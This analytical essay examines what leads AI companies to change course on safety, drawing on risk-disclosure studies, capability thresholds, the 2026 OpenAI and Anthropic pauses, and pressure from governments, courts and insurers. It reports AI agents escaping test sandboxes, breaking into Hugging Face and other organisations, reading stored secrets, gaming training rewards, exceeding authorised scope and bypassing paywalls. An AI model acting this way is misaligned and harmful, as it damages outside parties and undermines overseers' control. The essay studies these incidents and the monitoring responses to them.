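The broadest evidence comes from *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers searched the companies' websites in early 2026, used a language model to filter nearly 14,000 search results, and kept 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. The model classified each relevant passage under the 24 risks used in the Delphi study, and people checked every classification. A company "acknowledged" a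 risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Thirty-two per cent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, cited by 41 per cent of the top 100. The table lists the five risks that the Delphi panel judged most severe and the share of the top 100 that acknowledged each.

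| Risk | Experts' mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Top 100 companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive racing between developers | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

Across all the risks comparable between the two studies, companies' acknowledgement of a risk was not clearly correlated with its expected severity. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks to which their own sector was vulnerable, but no more likely to acknowledge those that experts thought they were responsible for addressing.

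The contrast is sharpest among developers of general-purpose AI, of whom 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals or values of the people who design or use them. This appears to support the argument from recorded harm, since algorithmic discrimination has a long public record and no catastrophe caused by misalignment has been recorded.

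But the percentages come from only 13 companies, of which eleven acknowledged discrimination as a risk and two acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders were worried about losing control of AI from the start. If both were added and acknowledged both risks, the counts would be thirteen of fifteen for discrimination and four of fifteen for misalignment. Discrimination would still be acknowledged more often, but the 15 per cent figure for misalignment is not a reliable estimate for frontier companies in general.

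A company that doesn't mention a risk in its public documents may still be addressing it. Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. The study also didn't count incidents, so it can't be used to determine whether companies acknowledge discrimination because it has happened so often, because it can get them sued, or because every other company mentions it.

Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to a real test. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed both before and after the event, they checked whether its filings mentioned that kind of risk. Language models did the labeling, and their labels agreed closely with a person's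 on a sample of 100 incidents.

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that kind of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. This result probably overstates how much companies disclosed, because a vague sentence about the risks of their AI could count as a match. The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2 per cent of "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power.

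Social system harms were about as common among the matched incidents as cases of false or misleading information, but the filings treated the two very differently, covering most of the false-information cases. The most likely reason is that social system harms cost companies less. A customer who relies on a wrong answer can complain, sue or leave. When Google changed its search algorithms in 2024 and cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites, the harm was recorded, but investors had little reason to care.

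Sometimes nobody knows whose AI system was involved in an incident. Of the 3,828 recorded incidents that involved malicious use, 1,706 have no company listed as the AI's provider or deployer. If no company is linked to a deepfake fraud, an executive who reads about it can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to do with her firm.

The timing of disclosures offers little evidence that incidents prompt them. In 1,049 cases the company had not disclosed the relevant risk before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 9 per cent of them. Where a filing already mentioned the risk, the company usually left the passage alone or made changes unrelated to the incident. A company that has learned from past accidents may have no need to rewrite its warning after each new one, so this second finding is weaker evidence that companies don't respond. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk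 in 93 per cent of its incidents, presumably because of earlier crashes.

Disclosure improved a great deal. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in company filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies began to mention many kinds of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, rather than adding each one as incidents of that kind accumulated. ChatGPT's popularity seems to have influenced the filings more than several years of recorded harm did.

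There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to frontier companies. First, filings show what lawyers think investors should know, and earlier research on cybersecurity found that after regulators issued guidance, firms began to list the risk regardless of their exposure to it. Second, the sample again leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

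### Which incidents draw a response

A company that says nothing to investors might still respond publicly. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. Richards and colleagues compared all 962 incidents by who built the system, who ran it and who was harmed, then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with a tagged response.

Of the 163 reports with the tag, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. In other cases a spokesperson had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a customer or supplier. Many reports recorded the reactions of victims, schools or politicians, but no company response. One of the five statements was a blog post by a Microsoft vice-president about Tay, a chatbot that had begun to post racist messages within a day of its release. Google published another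 after its Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn and improve, but did not specify what they would do differently.

The database suggests that companies do not respond more often when it is clear who is to blame. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and run the system made up 45 per cent of the total but only 33 per cent of those with a response. Some of the strongest reactions followed deepfakes whose makers nobody could identify. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators promised new laws.

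Companies' responses also seem to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft wrote its blog post after Tay insulted ordinary users, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues rightly call this evidence tentative, since 48 incidents tagged by a few editors are not a representative sample. Companies may also fix things quietly. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the securities filings. Companies respond to people who can make trouble for them, and often don't respond to well-documented harm to people who can't.

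### Share prices and later conduct

If incidents reliably lowered a company's value, even managers who cared only about shareholders would have to take them seriously. A few studies have tested this by comparing a share's return around an incident with the return expected without it. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced firm value. Allmendinger's team cites work by Jiang and others that found a smaller reaction when the company had already disclosed the risk, so investors seem to react more strongly when an incident surprises them.

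*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21 per cent at five American firms. I would put little weight on this figure because, with only five firms, one unrelated piece of bad news could account for much of the result.

These studies mostly concern businesses that use AI rather than train frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares to study. No study appears to follow frontier companies from an incident, through a loss of value, to a change in what they train or release. Each link needs its own evidence, because a company might lose value without its managers drawing any lesson about safety, and managers might change course after an incident that investors ignored.

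Companies sometimes do change in response to harm. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta closed Facebook's face recognition system eight months after a court approved the Illinois settlement. But regulators were pressing Cruise, and the settlement had cost Meta a great deal of money, so neither case shows that recorded harm alone is enough to make a company act. An incident may also influence a company more when its own models cause it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

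### Capability thresholds as a trigger

Frontier companies wrote rules about AI-assisted biological weapons although nobody had used a frontier model to carry out a biological attack. The rules rely on capability thresholds instead of a past event. Recorded harm is therefore not necessary for corporate attention, and the disinformation cases suggest that it is not sufficient either.

Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could derive capability thresholds from expected harm. It would first set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept. It would then work out how a model might lead to that harm, which abilities would push the risk over the limit (these become the capability thresholds), and which safeguards would bring the risk back under it.

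To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance that amateurs carry out a successful biological attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. A model that could guide a novice through the difficult steps might raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, and the expected toll to 100 deaths a year. If the company has decided that its model may add no more than 20 expected deaths a year, it should release the model only with safeguards that prevent at least 70 of the 90 it would otherwise add.

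The company does not have to repeat this calculation before every release. It can write the ability into its policy and have testers look for it. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats, described earlier, is an example. Testers can run experiments on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, difficult as that question is, but not on how many terrorists will attempt an attack.

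Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release by themselves, and a company that had to stay under a numerical limit would be tempted to produce low estimates. But a risk threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for managers to decide later that a finished model's risk happens to be acceptable. In 2024 they found that companies did not appear to have set clear risk thresholds. Without them, outsiders can see which capability thresholds a company has chosen but not how much risk it accepted in choosing them.

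A threshold has clear advantages over an incident database for getting managers' attention. A model can cross it without anyone being harmed, reporting the harm or claiming compensation. The test result also arrives while managers are deciding whether to release the model, and the attention-based view of the firm suggests that this timing matters. The company has also already said what it must do in response to the result, as when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and restricted access to its full abilities.

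A threshold can still miss a dangerous ability if nobody thought to list it or if the tests fail to bring it out. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harm that builds up from millions of ordinary uses, none of them alarming. The Delphi panel put concentration of power among the most severe risks, but a company could test its model for every ability in its policy without learning anything about that risk.

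## What led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt work in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work at least five times. Neither company stopped completely, and both kept selling their existing products. But a frontier company that halts work loses time to its rivals, so these cases are some of the best evidence of what leads such companies to change their decisions because of safety.

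There are three obvious explanations for the halt. The companies may have stopped because their own models accidentally did damage and they realised they could not reliably contain them. A model may have reached a capability threshold in testing. Or outsiders may have learned of a problem, which would have made continuing look reckless. If publicity was the main cause, a company that privately knew of a problem would have carried on until others learned of it. If thresholds were the main cause, it would have stopped after a bad test result even if nobody had been harmed. The order of events is only a rough guide to the cause, since managers may also stop work because they expect news of a problem to leak.

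| Company and date | What it knew when it acted | Who outside knew | What it halted, and for how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 19 July | Its agents had broken into its own systems and, it learned a day later, Hugging Face's | The public knew of the Hugging Face breach, but not who was behind it until 21 July | Training of its latest models for release, two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | To secure its systems and improve monitoring and alignment |
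| Anthropic, 23 July | Models might have reached the internet during tests | Apparently nobody | All cyber evaluations, then riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level | Apparently nobody | Astra work below a new security standard, some of it for weeks | Its own safety framework |
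| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training had gained limited internet access | Apparently nobody | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, 11 days | The failure of containment |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra had shown unauthorised behaviour | Apparently nobody | A planned release, open-ended | To balance capability against that behaviour |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

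Hugging Face caught the intrusion. It reported the attack to the police and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to start stopping the tests that day. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI admitted its part the next day.

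OpenAI began stopping the tests before it knew it was responsible for the breach in the news. This makes it less likely that publicity caused that first, narrow stop.

The previous two months make OpenAI look worse, because it continued the work after each of three incidents that outsiders did not know about. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, agents caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, removed some of the agents' access and resumed the tests.

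We would expect that if only publicity makes a company stop, but also if the warnings never reached anyone who understood them. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. As far as anyone has reported, the agents had not yet harmed an outside company at that point. OpenAI later conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its account fits the attention-based view of the firm well, though a company under investigation has an obvious reason to blame confusion rather than indifference.

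### Why the causes run together in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, but it can also learn to get the reward by cheating. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026).

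OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI also stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company would naturally rather be seen as following its principles than as responding to an accident.

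The dates suggest that the breach mattered more, at least for the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed the two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and said it had used them to harden its training systems. Staff may have seen worrying results from Astra before the formal conclusion, but the threshold is unlikely to have been the main cause. Publicity is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's role had been public since 21 July.

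OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August for two reasons that cannot be separated. In July, it had failed to contain agents less capable than Astra, and the new test results suggested that Astra's successors, which the larger runs were meant to train, would be even harder to contain. Stricter isolation and closer monitoring were the remedy for both problems. Even OpenAI's executives may not know whether they would have held back the run for either reason alone.

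The halt was costly but limited. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of delay. Monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

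### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's decision of 7 August is the best case for thresholds. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI stopped all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and a significant part of that work was still on hold on 18 August.

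Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Apparently no journalist or regulator had learned of the results before OpenAI itself took the news to Axios. OpenAI had described the danger in its framework, first published in December 2023, when no model was close to such abilities. After finding signs of that danger, it stopped some of its work before the model had hurt anyone outside the company.

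But OpenAI reached this conclusion 16 days after admitting the breach, and "cannot rule out" is a matter of judgement. Its staff had just seen GPT-5.6 Sol, which they had rated one level lower, take part in an attack on another company, and they may well have become less willing to give Astra the benefit of the doubt. In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks, with added safeguards. A Critical rating also calls for stronger safeguards during development, which limits the comparison between the two decisions.

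OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra that month, initially limiting the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold therefore delayed and restricted the release but did not prevent it, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The breach also influenced that judgement. OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not do its assigned work. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI wrote and marked the test itself, and one good result does not show how Astra will behave elsewhere. Still, OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release partly on evidence that came from the accident, so by September "accident" and "threshold"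 were no longer fully separate explanations.

### Anthropic checks its own records

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of an accident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Staff started reading transcripts on 23 July, saw signs that Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day, they had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

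The earliest of these incidents occurred in April. In the most serious, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told that the machines were offline.

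Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It is therefore fairly clear that Anthropic acted before outsiders knew, and on a suspicion, before it had confirmed any damage, whereas in late June a suspicion had not been enough to make OpenAI act.

Publicity about OpenAI contributed to Anthropic's halt by prompting it to check its own transcripts. These had existed for up to three months without anyone at Anthropic noticing the breaches, and the company stopped because of what it found. Had OpenAI kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running the same tests for some time. This is a good argument for making companies disclose their accidents, since a rival may have the same problem without knowing it.

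According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Google had disclosed it earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic might have checked their tests before July.

### Who paused, and who said so

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted OpenAI, which was pausing some work, with Anthropic. The previous Friday, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

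Twelve days later, on 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after the incidents. Most of that training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for review. The pause probably overlapped with the days when Axios was describing Anthropic as the company that saw no need for one.

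Anthropic may have been consistent, since a company can pause risky exercises without pausing a model's development, and OpenAI's halt seems to have been broader. But Axios could compare only what the companies had announced, which on 19 August did not reliably show what they had stopped. Ranking companies by the number of pauses they report can mislead in the same way, because a secretive company will appear to have had less to worry about.

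Anthropic's post also described two earlier interventions that don't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after staff saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. Both decisions arose from staff concerns about what they saw in training. There had been no public accident, no formal threshold is known to have been crossed, and outsiders did not know about either decision.

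No one outside the company can check these cases, which would otherwise be the most reassuring. Anthropic first described them while answering for its breaches, when it had a strong incentive to show that it had been careful beforehand. The April overhaul was also imperfect, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about environments that were in fact faulty.

Some later delays were preventive too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company announced another delay on 30 November, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said was not linked to any incident.

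### A quicker halt in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, adds that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model contacting an outside chatbot, and that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

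The known consequences were trivial compared with those of July. A closer comparison is late May, when OpenAI staff had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. The company carried on in May, but in September it halted its most important training for a week and a half.

By the September pause, OpenAI had better monitoring and clearer rules about who should respond, and it had seen what a small failure could lead to. State attorneys general were also asking it to preserve documents. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, a few days after the incident, that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. Publicity may therefore have widened or prolonged a halt that an accident began. The comparison does show that the size of an accident is a poor predictor of the response.

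OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while that training was still paused. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No one outside OpenAI is known to have seen the results before the company acted on them. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date.

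OpenAI based its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on testing, but not obviously on a capability threshold, which concerns what a model is able to do. It had already sold a model with Critical cyber abilities because it believed that the safeguards, including the model's own restraint, were good enough. GPT-6.1 Astra's restraint had failed. The shelving may therefore be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the Critical rating is, although it came eight days after another accident and under intense scrutiny.

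### Accidents that did not stop anything

A list of halts overstates how often accidents stop work, because it leaves out the accidents after which work continued. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 such incidents. The count is an allegation, and many of the incidents may be minor. But if it is roughly right, the great majority of them did not lead to a publicly known halt.

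In a safety report on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sometimes got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, including on government websites. One case involved vote counts that the state of Georgia sells to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation* cites a source who said that Anthropic had told the state and the White House weeks before the public learned that Georgia was involved. Anthropic said it had added controls to block such behaviour, but did not mention a pause. The incident was publicised, unauthorised and connected to an election, but it caused no serious damage, since Claude had not touched the voter registration system or changed any records.

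Accidents may matter most for what they reveal about a company's tests. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for the behaviour involved, including one that a model cannot complete without breaking the rules. OpenAI similarly built a new test for Astra. A company that relied only on thresholds and tests written before July would have missed the behaviour that caused the damage.

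### OpenAI's new rules

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring companies to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company set out its wider rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and says the Hugging Face breach showed that isolation alone was not enough.

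The Insider reports that the company has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the system fails, frontier research models stop too. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification.

In June, the on-call staff saw suspicious activity and judged that it was not serious enough to stop the test. They would have faced a different decision under OpenAI's current rules. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now tells staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

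## Pressure from governments, courts, insurers and campaigners

When OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026, they usually did so before outsiders knew of the problem. Outsiders can still influence such decisions, because managers can anticipate how a prosecutor or a newspaper would react to an accident. But outside pressure does not always favour safety, and some of it, including from the American government, has pushed companies to accept fewer limits.

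### Which outsiders managers notice

Mitchell, Agle and Wood argued in 1997 that stakeholder salience, the amount of attention managers give a group, depends on the group's power, legitimacy and urgency. A group has power if it can use force, money or damage to the company's reputation to get the company to do something it would not otherwise do. It has legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper. Its claim is urgent if it cannot wait and matters a great deal to the group. Managers respond quickly to a group they think has all three attributes, and easily ignore a group with only one.

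A group that lacks power can sometimes borrow it. Mitchell and his co-authors gave the example of the Alaskans whose coast the tanker *Exxon Valdez* polluted in 1989. Their claims were legitimate and urgent, but they could do little to Exxon until the state government and the courts took up their cause. Parents who say that a chatbot harmed their child are in much the same position. A rough rating of the groups around frontier AI companies in late 2026 might look like this:

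| Group | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Pentagon | High: they can shut a company out of government work | High by office, though judges disagree about how they have used it | High |
| State attorneys general | High: they can sue and demand documents | High | High |
| European Commission | High: it can fine a company or recall a model | High in Europe, disputed in Washington | Moderate |
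| Congress | High, but hard to use while it is divided | High | Low in 2026, probably higher in 2027 |
| Users and families who sue | Low on their own | High | High |
| Insurers | Moderate: they can refuse cover | High | Low |
| Safety advocates and policy experts | Low, except through a company's own staff | High at companies that share their concern | High |
| Street protesters | Low | Disputed | High |

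The theory can become circular, because it is easy to rate a group as powerful once we know that it got its way. In 1999 Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld tested the theory on the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found that the three attributes were associated with greater attention from the executives. But the same executives rated both the groups' attributes and their own attention, which may have inflated the association. The theory also doesn't predict what a group will ask for. The White House and the state attorneys general score about the same on the three attributes, but they have often wanted opposite things.

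### Self-regulation to head off the law

A company that expects people to demand a law may act first, which is called pre-emption. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out an economic theory of it in 2000. In their theory, people who want a stricter rule have to spend money to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If companies have already cleaned up voluntarily, a law would gain these people less, and they may decide that lobbying for it isn't worth the expense.

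Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to a campaign's supporters, and winning it would cost them $30 million. If companies voluntarily deliver $20 million of the benefit, the law would add only $30 million, so the supporters have no reason to keep campaigning. If a scandal brings in enough volunteers to cut the campaign's cost to $10 million, the companies would have to deliver $40 million of the benefit to prevent the law.

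Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea with data on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases fell faster where more people belonged to such groups. This fits the theory, though firms in those states may also have had more environmentally minded customers and employees.

The theory predicts that companies will adopt voluntary measures when a law becomes likely but is not yet certain, and will go only as far as needed to prevent it. If the threat fades, they will stop adding measures. Once a law is certain to pass, self-regulation can't prevent it, so companies do better to lobby over the wording.

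AI companies' record only partly fits the theory that firms regulate themselves to pre-empt legislation. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House voluntary safety commitments. Congress was holding hearings on AI at the time and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so the theory would predict such commitments. But founders who already feared AI might have made the same promises even if no law had been likely. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon kept the promise they made in Seoul just as the American government was turning against regulation, although European rules were on the way.

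### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). These duties attach to the model itself, however customers intend to use it. The American state laws instead cover high-revenue companies that train very large models.

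| Law | In effect | Main duties of a frontier developer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
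| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, groups it with California's and New York's as the flagship state laws. He says most of them would be overridden if Congress stopped states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports.

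California's fines are small for the companies that would pay them. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of any such developer's annual revenue. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would worry most executives more than either fine.

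SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework legally binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law probably wasn't the reason, because Anthropic had already published a separate document to comply with it. Companies that keep two documents can make bolder commitments in the one the state does not enforce.

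The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without a new AI law. On 30 September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The commission can usually seek fines only when a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, so such an investigation first makes companies hand over documents and answer questions.

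### Lawsuits over harm to users

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. According to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they produced chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product.

OpenAI announced parental controls within about a week of the suit and launched them before the end of September. It also began work on estimating users' ages. The speed suggests that the suit mattered, but federal and state officials were also pressing OpenAI that month. The Federal Trade Commission ordered it and six other companies to explain how they protected children from their chatbots. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, wrote to it about child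 safety.

Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play characters, went further. In late 2025, after several families had sued it, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI's controls cost the company much less. Florida later pointed out in its complaint against OpenAI that these controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports.

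On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in several of the suits, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for coming off her medication that January. She died around 12 February. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports a *New York Times* finding that she had voiced concern about the schedule at least 158 times. OpenAI answered that the model was old and that newer ones are better at recognising such situations. The earlier suits may have hastened GPT-4o's retirement, but companies also retire models because few people still use them.

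Lawsuits against OpenAI have since multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. Florida had brought similar claims in June. In the same month, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company, according to Tom's Hardware.

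In their cases over chatbots and children, these states rely mostly on consumer-protection laws much older than ChatGPT. The penalties could be far larger than any under SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta over social media, a jury counted 75,000 violations, and the penalty came to $375 million at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. The same number of violations at Florida's maximum would come to $750 million.

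The lawsuits have also begun to cover loss of control. Several cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research. If that argument succeeds, companies that don't keep to an announced safety budget will risk a claim of deception, and some might decide not to announce one.

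OpenAI has some strong defences. Families must show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult after a suicide, and that the company had a duty to prevent it. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Some claims may also be weak. One man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

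OpenAI will need to do more than show that its rivals behaved the same way. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio on board. Most tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can gain legal force in the same way, since a court may use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

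### When insurance can regulate

An insurer can refuse to cover a risky company, charge it more or insist on an audit. So far insurers have mostly moved towards refusing cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude claims arising from AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

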